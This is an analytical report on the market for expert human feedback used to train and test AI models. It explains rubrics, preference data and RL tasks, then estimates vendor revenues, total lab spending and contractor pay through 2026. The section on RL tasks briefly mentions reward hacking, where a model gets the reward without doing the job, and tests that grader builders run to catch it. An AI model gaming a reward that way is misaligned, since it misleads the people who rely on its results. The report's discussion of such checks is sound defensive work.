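# Demand for and price of expert human feedback for AI, 2026 to 2036

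## What expert human feedback is and how it is bought

Expert human feedback is the work that doctors, lawyers, accountants, programmers and other specialists do to train and test AI models. They write sample answers, judge models' answers, write grading criteria and build practice tasks. The main buyers are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs buy much of this work from vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit and manage the specialists.

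Experts give feedback after a model's first round of training, called pre-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. If a user asks about the tax on a house sale, it may continue with three more questions in the same style, because many web pages list one question after another.

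Post-training is everything developers do to a model after its initial training. They can show the model good answers and train it to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A simple check can score a sum or a piece of code, but not the answers to most questions. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write an exact formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use people's recorded judgments instead.

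### Five products from one tax question

Suppose a user writes: "I'm single. I bought my house in Ohio for $300,000, lived in it for six years and just sold it for $600,000. How much of the profit do I owe federal tax on?" US law lets a single owner exclude up to $250,000 of the profit if they owned and lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The profit here is $300,000, so $50,000 is taxable. An accountant who knows this can use it to produce five things that a lab will pay for.

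The simplest form of expert feedback is a written answer. The accountant writes the reply the model should give, including the figure, the rule and the condition attached to it, and the lab uses it for supervised fine-tuning. Workers often call this a "golden output", according to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 of them. Some also write down every step they took, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

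A comparison takes less effort. The model produces two replies, and the accountant marks which is better and sometimes by how much. People can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. Collections of such choices are called preference data. The lab uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual formula links the scores to the choices:

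P(accountant prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance is 50 percent if the two scores are equal and 88 percent if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions best fit the recorded choices, and the lab then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. The weakness is that a single score combines accuracy, tone, length and the taste of whoever compared the answers.

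A rubric separates these things. It is a list of criteria, usually with points, against which anyone can grade any answer to the question. For the house sale it might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that $50,000 of the gain is taxable | +10 |
| States that a single owner can exclude up to $250,000 | +8 |
| Explains the two-out-of-five-years test | +5 |
| Mentions that selling costs and improvements reduce the gain | +3 |
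| Applies the $500,000 exclusion for married couples | −8 |

A reply that meets the first three criteria but not the fourth scores 23 of 26 points, or 0.88. A reply that explains the two-year test but uses the married couple's exclusion scores below zero.

The point scale here follows *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI test for which 182 law and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The criteria had weights from −10 to +10. Each had to cover exactly one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information a grader needs, so that someone with no legal training could apply it. A typical rubric had 16 or 17 criteria. Tax teachers have long marked exams in much the same way. The German test set in *SteuerLLM* (2026) takes old university tax exams and splits each reference solution into separately graded legal statements.

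Rubrics are useful to labs because once the accountant has written one, another model can use it to grade thousands of attempts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested this in training and got significantly better results than with a judge that simply rated each answer on a scale.

The fourth product is a reinforcement learning (RL) task, in which the model does a job instead of answering a question. The accountant and an engineer might prepare a folder with the purchase deed, a closing statement showing $30,000 in agent's commission, a $10,000 invoice for an added bathroom and a $2,000 bill for repainting the hall. They then write a prompt instructing the model to fill in the tax return. The commission and the bathroom reduce the gain but the repainting doesn't, so the taxable amount is now $10,000. The grader can be a few lines of code that check one field of the form. A model that wrongly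 deducts the repainting arrives at $8,000 and gets no reward. The RL environment is the software in which the model works, here the folder and a copy of a tax program.

Such tasks are hard to make. Barber and Denain interviewed people at labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI, and the interviewees repeatedly raised the problem of reward hacking, where a model finds a way to get the reward without doing the job. Tasks must also be the right difficulty. The model learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time.

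Builders therefore test the grader before they test the model. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of 50 banking tasks, checked that a reference solution to every task earned full reward, and also ran a control that did nothing. *Navital Gym* (2026), which covers Indian office work, went further and ran scripted programs that should fail. On its public set of sales-tax tasks, a program that read everything but made two careless mistakes still scored 80 percent, so a model could do well on that set without doing the accounting carefully.

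Lastly, specialists test finished models. This may mean the same materials in a different role, kept out of training so that the model can't have seen the answers. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) reuses test returns that human experts wrote to check a company's tax software, and its main measure counts a return only if all of it is right, since the tax authority would accept nothing less. Or it may mean asking people directly. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals compare work by models with work by human experts, without telling them which was which. They rated 47.6 percent of the output of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the human's or better. (That was in 2025, and the model is long out of date.)

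Training and testing products also overlap in the market. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's public index of model performance uses the same kind of rubrics and tasks that the company's contractors help create for customers. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for test environments by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

### From crowd work to specialist work

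For most of the 2010s, human feedback for AI was cheap work that needed little training. Crowd workers drew boxes around cars in photographs or labeled comments as friendly or hostile. Chatbots created demand for people who could write well and judge writing. Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of workers to write sample replies for ChatGPT and grade its answers. OpenAI's 2022 instructions to its labelers, which Lambert has republished, include pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are.

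By early 2025, Dzieza writes, people in the industry worried that this method had stopped yielding improvements. It produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Barber and Denain trace the change in method to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs then wanted to train models in a similar way for law, finance and medicine, where no such checks existed, so they began paying professionals to write them.

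The vendors changed with their customers. Mercor started in 2023 by placing Indian software engineers with American companies. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy Deeptune, a startup that builds copies of office software for AI agents to practice in, according to Quinn's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile published by one of Mercor's investors.

Basic labeling is still a big part of the data market, according to Quinn, and Dzieza found about 5,000 people on a single Mercor project tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. A vendor's total revenue therefore mixes expert work with work that almost anyone could do, and few vendors publish the split.

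### One order, from request to delivery

A lab that finds its model weak on personal tax might order 1,000 new questions, each with a rubric, for $500,000. These figures are invented, but the total is close to Lambert's figure for a typical contract for human data delivered in several batches.

According to Mindrift, a vendor, its staff then work out with the lab what counts as a good item, estimate how many experts they need and design the sequence of writing, checking and correction. After that, they write guidelines, do some of the tasks themselves to find ambiguous cases, and may run a pilot. The lab normally keeps the resulting instructions secret.

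Meanwhile the vendor recruits workers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls these companies labor middlemen, and much of their value to a lab is how fast they can staff a project. Mercor uses software to interview applicants. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former content marketer, talked on camera to an AI interviewer called Melvin, and weeks later received an offer that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Some recruits have no professional license. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (November 30, 2026), the science journalist John Horgan published an email inviting him to join Mercor's network of "generalists", who write prompts and reference answers and grade the reasoning of models.

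The accountants then start work as contractors, usually without knowing who the customer is. Some people on such projects work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, according to Fortune. A second accountant reviews each rubric and sends it back with corrections. Akyürek and colleagues also used this arrangement, then had an independent expert check the rubrics. The expert agreed with 93.9 percent of the criteria. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed thought this supervision, more than finding the experts, was the hard part of the business.

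The vendor delivers in batches. The lab trains on a batch, measures whether the model improved, and decides whether to order more, change the design or stop. Lambert warns that buyers throw out much of the first batches while the two sides are still settling what they want. Here is who gets what, if writing one item takes three hours, reviewing it takes one, and both accountants earn $80 an hour:

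| Step | Who does the work | Who is paid, per item |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping, design, recruiting | The vendor's staff and software | The vendor covers this from its $180 |
| Writing the question and rubric | First accountant, 3 hours | $240 to the accountant |
| Review | Second accountant, 1 hour | $80 to the accountant |
| Delivery and acceptance | The lab's researchers | $500 to the vendor, which keeps $180 |

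The vendor's profit and the cost of rejected work also come out of the $180. Labs have been building more environments in-house, partly to avoid paying the vendor's margin and partly to keep their training plans private, and vendor revenue doesn't include that spending.

### Hours, pay, price and spending

The example contains all the quantities that a forecast has to keep separate. Hours worked are the accountants' 4,000 hours, and hourly pay is the $80 they receive. (Real offers vary widely. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed typical advertised rates in law, medicine and finance from $24 on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest.) The price per item is the $500 that the lab pays for one finished question with its rubric. Spending is that price times the number of items, or $500,000.

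From the vendor's side, the same $500,000 is gross revenue: everything it bills, before it pays its contractors. The part that goes to the contractors is the payout share, here $320 of every $500, or 64 percent. So

price per item = hours per item × hourly pay ÷ payout share

and 4 × $80 ÷ 0.64 gives back the $500.

Vendors rarely publish annual revenue and instead report a run rate, which is one month's revenue times twelve. If our vendor delivers the whole order in two months, it bills $250,000 a month and can report a run rate of $3 million, even if the lab never orders again and the year's revenue is $500,000. Mercor said in June 2026 that its run rate had reached $2 billion, which implied billings of about $167 million in a month, not $2 billion over the previous year.

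Spending and pay can easily move in opposite directions. Suppose that a year later more accountants want this work, and the vendor can fill the project at $60 an hour. If the hours per item and the payout share stay the same, the price per item falls to $375. At that price the lab orders 3,000 items instead of 1,000. It now spends $1,125,000, more than twice as much as before, while each accountant earns a quarter less per hour. Mercor made a pay cut of about this size when it ended the $21 video-tagging project and invited the same people to do the same job under a new name for $16.

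The price per item can also rise while pay falls. As models improve, easy questions stop being useful, and a question that the model still gets wrong may take eight hours to write and check instead of four. At $60 an hour, that item costs the lab $750, 50% more than in the first year. Exclusivity also raises the price, though the person who wrote the item may earn no more for it. Founders of two environment startups told Barber and Denain that a lab pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment or task as for one that the seller can also offer to competitors.

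## How much AI developers spend on human data

"Human data" is the industry's name for anything that people make to order for training or testing AI models, from a tag on a video to an accountant's rubric. Nobody publishes reliable statistics on what developers spend on it. The best-known estimates are $3.77 billion for 2024, more than $10 billion for 2025 and about $7 billion a year in 2026. These figures probably measure different things, since together they imply that spending nearly tripled and then fell by about a third in a year when two of the largest vendors were growing several times over.

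Estimates of what AI developers spend on human data come from adding up vendors' billings, from buyers' disclosures and leaked budgets, or from market research firms' totals. None of these separates experts' work from basic labeling, so each estimate is an upper limit on what developers spend on experts.

### What the vendors bill

A vendor's gross revenue is the right measure of what labs spend, since it includes the money the vendor passes on to its contractors. Handshake, a job site for students, started selling expert work to AI labs in early 2025. Its chief executive, Garrett Lord, said on August 31, 2026 that the new business had reached about $1 billion in revenue. According to Huxiu's *A Campus Recruiting Platform Gains a $1 Billion AI Training Business in a Year* (2026), an article in Chinese, Handshake pays 60 to 70 percent of that to experts and keeps about $300 million.

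Huxiu presents the $1 billion as annual revenue, but it must be a run rate. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* put the business's annualized gross revenue at $5 million to $10 million a few months after its launch, $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion by about the middle of the year. In November 2025 it had passed $150 million, as Dzieza and Field (2025) report in *Feeding the machine*, an article for The Verge. If billings rose smoothly between those dates, Handshake billed something like $600 million in the twelve months to August 2026. The same method gives about $0.9 billion for calendar 2026 if billings stay at their summer level. If they double by December, it gives $1.1 billion. (Lord said he could already see $2 billion coming, without naming a date.)

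The older vendors' revenue is harder to establish. SiliconANGLE's *Data labeling startup Surge AI reportedly seeking $1B in first capital raise* (2025), which draws on anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters, put Surge AI's annual revenue at more than $1 billion and Scale AI's 2024 sales at $870 million. Sacra, which estimates the revenue of private companies, gives somewhat higher figures in its profiles *Surge AI* and *Scale AI*. Its latest estimate for Surge is for 2024. The lack of a newer one is a serious gap because Surge was the biggest of these companies in 2024.

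Scale's revenue also includes much besides human data for AI labs. The company has labeled camera images for car makers, sells software and has a $249 million contract with the US Department of Defense. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of it, and rival labs moved to other suppliers. Even so, Scale reportedly expected revenue of $2 billion that year, though it declined to comment on the figure on the record. It told Dzieza and Field that its data business and its applications business each bring in nine figures, or between $100 million and $1 billion. So even if Scale reached $2 billion in 2025, less than half of it came from data.

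Among the smaller companies, micro1, a former staffing agency, reached annualized revenue of $100 million in 2025, according to a Reuters report that Dzieza and Field cite. AfterQuery, which sells expert-made training data, advertises a run rate above $100 million at the top of its essay *Expert Data as the Bottleneck in AI Training*. Dzieza and Field also describe fast growth at Turing, Labelbox and Invisible Technologies, but without revenue totals. (Invisible posted twentyfold increases, from an unstated base.)

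Mercor has the most complete revenue record. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published on July 21, 2026, gives gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of the year. Mercor's co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the June run rate at $2 billion, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Sacra's profile *Mercor* estimates that the run rate reached $3 billion at the end of October.

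| Vendor | Date | Revenue | Actual or run rate | Gross or net | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | 2024 | Over $1B | Actual | Probably gross | Anonymous sources, via SiliconANGLE |
| Surge AI | 2024 | $1.2B | Run rate | Probably gross | Estimate by Sacra |
| Scale AI | 2023 | $760M | Run rate | Probably gross | Sacra |
| Scale AI | August 2024 | Nearly $1B | Run rate | Probably gross | Company, via Sacra |
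| Scale AI | 2024 | $870M | Actual | Probably gross | Press report, via SiliconANGLE |
| Scale AI | 2025 | $2B | Company's reported expectation | Not stated | Dzieza and Field |
| Mercor | End of 2023 | $1M | Run rate | Gross | Sacra |
| Mercor | End of 2024 | $34.6M | Run rate | Gross | Sacra |
| Mercor | September 2025 | $500M | Run rate | Gross | Company, via Dzieza and Field |
| Mercor | End of 2025 | $760M | Run rate | Gross | Sacra |
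| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614M | Actual | Gross | Leaked documents, via The Information |
| Mercor | June 2026 | $2B | Run rate | Gross | Company, via Riley |
| Mercor | October 2026 | $3B | Run rate | Gross | Estimate by Sacra |
| Handshake (AI only) | November 2025 | $150M | Run rate | Probably gross | Dzieza and Field |
| Handshake (AI only) | January 2026 | $550M | Run rate | Gross | Anonymous sources, via The Information |
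| Handshake (AI only) | August 2026 | About $1B | Run rate | Gross; about $300M net | Company, via Huxiu |
| micro1 | 2025 | $100M | Run rate | Not stated | Press report, via Dzieza and Field |
| AfterQuery | 2026 | Over $100M | Run rate | Not stated | AfterQuery |

The revenue figures for Surge and Scale are probably gross, meaning they include payments to workers. This is an inference from the fact that Sacra treats those payments as a cost that comes out of the companies' revenue.

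None of the figures comes from a vendor's published, audited accounts. Appen, an older labeling company listed in Australia, publishes such accounts, but it has lost 97 percent of its market value since August 2020 and is a poor guide to current spending.

### Mercor's revenue in 2026

Mercor's 2026 revenue lies between $1.2 billion, which is double the table's first-half figure, and $3 billion, which is its annualized run rate in October.

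The first thing to settle is how fast Mercor was growing, because reports differ on what its first-half revenue was 70 percent higher than. The Information wrote that the $614 million was "up 70% from all of last year". A Chinese summary, Zhidongxi's *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), turned this into growth of 70 percent over the same period a year earlier. Either way, the earlier period has revenue of

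$614 million ÷ 1.70 = $361 million

and the question is whether Mercor took that in over six months of 2025 or over all twelve.

The Information's wording is right, and Mercor billed about $361 million in all of 2025. It could not have billed that much in the first half alone, because that would have required an average of $60 million a month, a run rate of more than $700 million. In September 2025, Foody announced a run rate of $500 million as a record. The figure fits a full year well: if billings grew at a steady rate from $2.9 million a month at the end of 2024 to $42 million in September and $63 million in December, they add up to about $320 million for the year. Sacra also gives all of 2025 as the basis for the comparison.

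The next step is to test how well run rates predict actual revenue. Mercor's billings went from $63 million in December 2025 to $167 million in June 2026, which is 17.5 percent growth a month if the rise was smooth:

(167 ÷ 63)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 0.175

The six months on that path add up to $694 million, 13 percent more than the $614 million Mercor billed. Either most of the growth came late in the period, or June was an unusually good month.

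Mercor told investors in the summer that it expected a run rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, according to Zhidongxi's summary. Sacra estimates that Mercor passed that level two months early.

| Assumption for July to December | Second half | All of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Billings stay at June's $167M a month | $1.00B | $1.61B |
| Billings rise steadily to Mercor's own year-end forecast | $1.22B | $1.84B |
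| Billings rise to Sacra's October estimate, then stay flat | $1.36B | $1.98B |
| Billings rise to Sacra's October estimate and keep growing at the same rate | $1.45B | $2.06B |

The first row is a lower bound because it assumes growth stopped in July. The last two rely on an outside estimate that Mercor has not confirmed. When the company raised $750 million in November, Foody's announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), gave no revenue figure, and Riley's report on the same day still used the June figure. If run rates overstate revenue in the second half as they did in the first, the third row falls to about $1.8 billion.

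A total of $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion is therefore plausible, and $1.9 billion is a reasonable single estimate. That estimate is five times Mercor's 2025 revenue but more than $1 billion below its latest run rate. Makers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) accounted for 91 percent of revenue in the first half. If that share holds for the full year, they will have paid Mercor about $1.7 billion.

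### What the buyers disclose

Buyers' accounts would be better evidence than any of this if they showed spending on human data. Companies that sell shares to the public in the US must file audited accounts, and Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists ten main takeaways from the filing, which include computing commitments of roughly $800 billion but no amount for human data. The income statements of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft show research and development as a single line, which combines engineers' salaries, computing and everything else.

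The remaining evidence comes from leaks and second-hand reports. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide on a recruiting software company's website, cites a 2025 Time magazine report that each major frontier lab was spending about $1 billion a year on human data. AfterQuery's essay gives the same figure for OpenAI's 2025 data budget. It also cites a September 2025 TechCrunch report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

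These figures agree with each other, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. AfterQuery and the recruiting company both gain if readers think the market is large. The Anthropic figure is an amount under discussion, and it's unclear whether the company went on to spend it. A budget for environments may also cover computing and the lab's own software engineers.

If five labs spent about $1 billion each, the total for 2025 was around $5 billion. Investors and people in the industry told Dzieza and Field that labs spent more than $10 billion that year, with the vast majority coming from "five or so companies". That would be close to $2 billion per lab. Both figures are round estimates that were not taken from accounts, so a twofold difference is not surprising.

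### What market research firms count

Lu reports that Grand View Research, a firm that sells market reports, estimates the "data collection and labeling" market was worth $3.77 billion in 2024 and expects it to grow by 28.4 percent a year. At that rate, it would reach $4.8 billion in 2025 and $6.2 billion in 2026.

The category doesn't match human data spending. It covers images, audio and text for customers in every industry, including car makers that pay people to outline pedestrians in video and shops that have their product photos labeled. Frontier labs are only some of the buyers. The definition also dates from when the main product was a label, so it is hard to say where newer products belong, such as a rubric or a copy of an accounting program with 50 tasks in it.

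Grand View's total for 2024 is plausible. Surge and Scale together took in about $1.9 billion, or half of it, and there were enough other labeling companies to account for the rest. But its growth rate is implausibly low. Mercor and Handshake together added about $2.5 billion in revenue between 2025 and 2026, while Grand View's growth rate implies that the entire market grew by only $1.4 billion. For both to be true, the combined revenue of all other labeling companies would have to have fallen by more than $1 billion during a boom.

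Other reports define the market differently. Sacra's profile of Scale cites a forecast that the data labeling market will reach $22 billion in 2027, nearly three times what Grand View's growth rate implies. The research firm Mordor Intelligence estimates that outside providers do 69 percent of data labeling work and customers' own staff do the rest. That estimate covers the whole labeling market, so it may not apply to frontier labs.

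### Why the totals disagree

Will DePue's essay *A Stargate for Data* (2026) estimates spending across all vendors at $7 billion, excluding work inside the labs. Dzieza and Field's article puts labs' total spending at $10 billion, which could include that internal work. If vendors do 69 percent of the work, $7 billion in vendor revenue would imply total spending of $10.1 billion, almost exactly the article's figure.

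The match is probably a coincidence. It relies on a percentage from a different market and compares figures from different years. Dzieza and Field published in December 2025, while DePue wrote after the rumor that Mercor had reached $2 billion, so in mid-2026 or later. By then Mercor and Handshake had grown several times larger. If $10 billion was right for 2025, total spending in 2026 should be well above that.

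The vendors' own revenue for 2025 also falls far short of $10 billion. Mercor billed $0.36 billion, and Handshake's AI business, which only took off at the end of the year, billed well under $0.1 billion. Even on the generous assumptions that Surge grew to $2 billion, Scale met its reported target of $2 billion entirely from human data, and micro1 billed $0.1 billion, the five companies total only about $4.5 billion. For the total to reach $10 billion, the labs would have had to spend more on their own staff and the remaining vendors than on these five together. That is possible, because large outsourcing companies also do this work and some labs hire experts directly, but nobody has published evidence of in-house spending on that scale.

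A simpler explanation is that people in the industry use "data spending" loosely. DePue's essay, for example, discusses work that experts make to order alongside licenses for existing archives and Anthropic's project to scan books. Licensing and scanning are ways of buying material that already exists, and they can be very expensive. If some of the insiders who spoke to Dzieza and Field included such purchases, or quoted run rates at a time of rapid growth, they could easily have reached $10 billion. A later entry for a journalism award, *The invisible labor of AI*, is worded so that the $10 billion appears to be what labs pay for Mercor's services.

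Double counting pushes in the same direction, though probably not by much. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. When a lab paid Scale for their work, the payment counted as Scale's revenue, and the part that Scale passed on counted again as Mercor's. Established vendors also came to Handshake looking for experts, which gave it its first hint of the new market. Adding up all three companies' revenue therefore counts some of the labs' money twice. Payments from other vendors can't be a large part of Mercor's current revenue, because only 9 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $55 million, came from anyone other than model makers, and some of that came from startups and banks. There is no such breakdown for the other vendors.

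### A range for 2026

The table below estimates total spending for 2026 by adding up its parts. The figures for Mercor and Handshake come from the calculations above. The rest are assumptions, which have less support further down the table.

| Part of the total | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $1.8B | $2.1B | Calculation above |
| Handshake | $0.9B | $1.1B | Billings stay at the summer level, or double by December |
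| Surge AI | $1.2B | $2.4B | No change since 2024, or twice as much |
| Scale AI, human data only | $0.5B | $1.0B | Upper half of "nine figures" |
| micro1 and AfterQuery | $0.2B | $0.4B | Latest run rates, or twice as much |
| Turing, Invisible, Labelbox, environment startups and others | $0.5B | $1.5B | A guess |
| **All vendors** | **$5.1B** | **$8.5B** | |
| Work inside the labs | $0.5B | $3.8B | 10 to 45 percent on top of vendors |
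| **Total** | **$5.6B** | **$12.3B** | |

The high figure for work inside the labs uses Mordor's split, in which customers' own staff do 31 units of work for every 69 done by outside providers, so in-house work equals 45 percent of outside work. The low figure is a guess at what a lab would spend if it did little more than write specifications and check deliveries.

AI developers will therefore spend roughly $6 billion to $12 billion on human data in 2026, with about $8 billion a reasonable single estimate. DePue's $7 billion falls inside the range for vendors. Starting from buyers' spending leads to a similar total. If five labs spent $5 billion in 2025, and the only change since then was the $2.5 billion that Mercor and Handshake added, the total for 2026 is $7.5 billion. A range calculated the same way as the one for 2026 puts 2025 spending at about $3 billion to $7 billion. That includes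 the $5 billion implied by the estimate of $1 billion per lab, but not the $10 billion from Dzieza and Field's insiders. If the insiders were right and were counting the same things, spending in 2026 is at least $12.5 billion, just above the top of the 2026 range.

In-house work is the largest source of error. Its low and high cases differ by more than $3 billion, and only the labs could narrow that gap. Surge is the second largest, because outsiders can't tell whether its revenue has doubled or stagnated since 2024. Mistaking Mercor's latest run rate for its annual revenue would add another $1.1 billion. The range also includes basic labeling, and Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told Dzieza and Field that demand for the older kinds of data keeps increasing too.

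## What experts earn and what buyers pay

Neither the labs nor the vendors publish what they pay for an hour of expert work, so job advertisements are the best public evidence. AITraining.jobs, a site that collects listings from the vendors' job boards every hour, had 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. The median rate across the site is $50 an hour, and a few offers to lawyers go as high as $400. Experts often earn less than the advertised rates because these don't account for unpaid time and gaps between projects. The lab pays more than the advertised rate, about $135 for an hour that earns the expert $90.

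### Advertised rates

Rates are higher for work that requires more training. These medians are from December 4 and 5, 2026:

| Kind of work | Median hourly rate | Roles counted |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | $50 | All countries |
| Coding | $60 | All countries |
| Law, medicine and finance | $80 | All countries |
| Mathematics and science | $90 | Open to US residents |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | $90 | Open to US residents |

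The overall median, from AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), is based on 3,262 advertised rates at 49 platforms. The site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) also gives a typical range of $35 to $140 for coding. The $80 figure for law, medicine and finance is a benchmark in one of the site's job listings, *Independent Consultant/Entrepreneur, Sales, Marketing & Business Strategy (Domain Expert)*.

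Pay differs more between platforms than between professions. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, Surge AI advertises a median of $300, which is 12.5 times the $24 at Volga Partners. Across ten kinds of work, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Including roles in all countries doubles the widest gap to 25 times, partly because Welo Data, which advertises $12, hires in different countries from Surge.

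The gaps remain wide within single professions, here again for roles in all countries:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10.0 | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI) | 7.1 | 11 |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 | 15 |
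| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 | 18 |

These gaps partly reflect differences in the work being compared. "Medicine and nursing" covers both surgeons and nursing assistants, so a platform that mostly wants surgeons appears to pay more than one that mostly wants assistants. Location also matters, because a vendor that accepts applicants from anywhere can fill a role at a rate few Americans would take. But a tenfold gap among accountants seems too large for seniority and location alone to explain, so vendors are probably also paying different rates for similar people.

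Lawyers get the highest offers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour in October. Specialists in condensed matter physics could get up to $170 and software engineers up to $120. These are the maximum rates for particular openings, and $400 is five times the median for law, medicine and finance.

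Such figures can easily be wrong. An earlier listing for the same profession, Mercor's *Civil Rights Attorney*, appeared on a legal job board on May 30, 2026, with pay of "$1,750 - $2,150 / hour" at the top, but the description gave the same amount per task. The task was to build a realistic copy of the lawyer's working files, including intake notes, pleadings, policy briefs and email threads. If this takes 20 hours, it pays $88 to $108 an hour. To earn $400 an hour, the lawyer would have to finish in about five hours.

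### What advertisements leave out

An advertised rate only applies to paid hours. Applicants take interviews and tests without pay, and many then go through unpaid training. The effective rate is

effective pay = advertised rate × paid hours ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

so a project that advertises $50 an hour and begins with 40 unpaid hours really pays $25 if it ends after 40 hours of paid work. If it lasts for 200 paid hours, it pays about $42. Short projects are therefore worth much less than long ones at the same rate.

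The forty-hour example comes from workers on Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI hires contractors. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter, reports it in a summary of a December 2025 investigation. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier workers in five countries said training and meetings were mostly unpaid. Counting that time, a language specialist in Portugal put the true rate at around $4 an hour, and a worker in the US put it at less than $5. These are the workers' own estimates, and their work was closer to general language work than to an oncologist's. But the same formula applies to the oncologist, who loses more from each unpaid hour.

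Advertisements also don't guarantee any hours. The former content marketer whom Mercor's AI interviewer screened had seen a listing for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. Ifeng's *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that her project paused two days after she started and that a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. She had been counting on the money for the first and last month's rent on an apartment.

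Mercor's own figures give a rough idea of how many hours people get. The company says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. According to Sacra, earlier company disclosures put payouts above $2 million a day and average pay above $85 an hour. That makes

$2 million × 7 ÷ $85 ≈ 165,000 hours a week

or five and a half hours per person. More recent numbers give a slightly higher result. If Mercor paid out two thirds of its June 2026 billings of $167 million, at the $110 an hour that EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports as its average for October, it bought about 233,000 hours a week, or just under eight per person. The inputs are rounded and come from different months, so the result could easily be off by half. It still points to a side job for most people. One pediatrician at a San Francisco hospital works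 10 hours a week on her Mercor contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Full-time work at the advertised rate is probably rare, and multiplying $110 by 2,000 hours a year gives an income that few of these workers have.

Some posts may never lead to a job. On December 5, AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 open roles, of which 369 had gone up since November 29. If the total is roughly stable, the average post stays up for about 13 weeks. AfterQuery's advertisement for a general data annotator at $43 an hour had been up for more than a year, as had one from Turing for a Python developer. A vendor that needs experts urgently would not leave an advertisement open that long, so old posts are more likely standing invitations to join a pool of candidates, and their rates may be out of date.

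Some advertisements don't state an hourly rate (54 of the 350 coding roles, for example), and some give a rate that looks hourly but uses another unit. Babel Audio offers Arabic transcribers up to $110 per "audio hour", meaning an hour of recorded speech. If a recording takes four times its own length to transcribe, that is at most $27.50 per hour of work.

The median also has a weakness, because it is based on advertised rates rather than hours worked. An advertisement for one cardiologist can affect it as much as an advertisement for a project with 5,000 people. Advertised rates are therefore good evidence of what vendors offer for scarce skills, but not of average pay per hour worked across the industry.

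### What a buyer pays for a $90 hour

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to Zhidongxi's Chinese summary of The Information's report on its finances. Sacra puts the share at 60 to 70 percent, the same range as Handshake's. At two thirds, an expert who earns $90 an hour costs the lab $135 an hour ($90 ÷ 0.667), and the vendor keeps $45.

Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. If contractors' pay is the only direct cost, these margins imply the following prices:

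| Period | Gross margin | Contractors' share | Lab's price for a $90 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 73% | $123 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33% | 67% | $134 |
| 2027, Mercor's forecast | 46% | 54% | $167 |
| 2030, Mercor's forecast | 56% | 44% | $205 |

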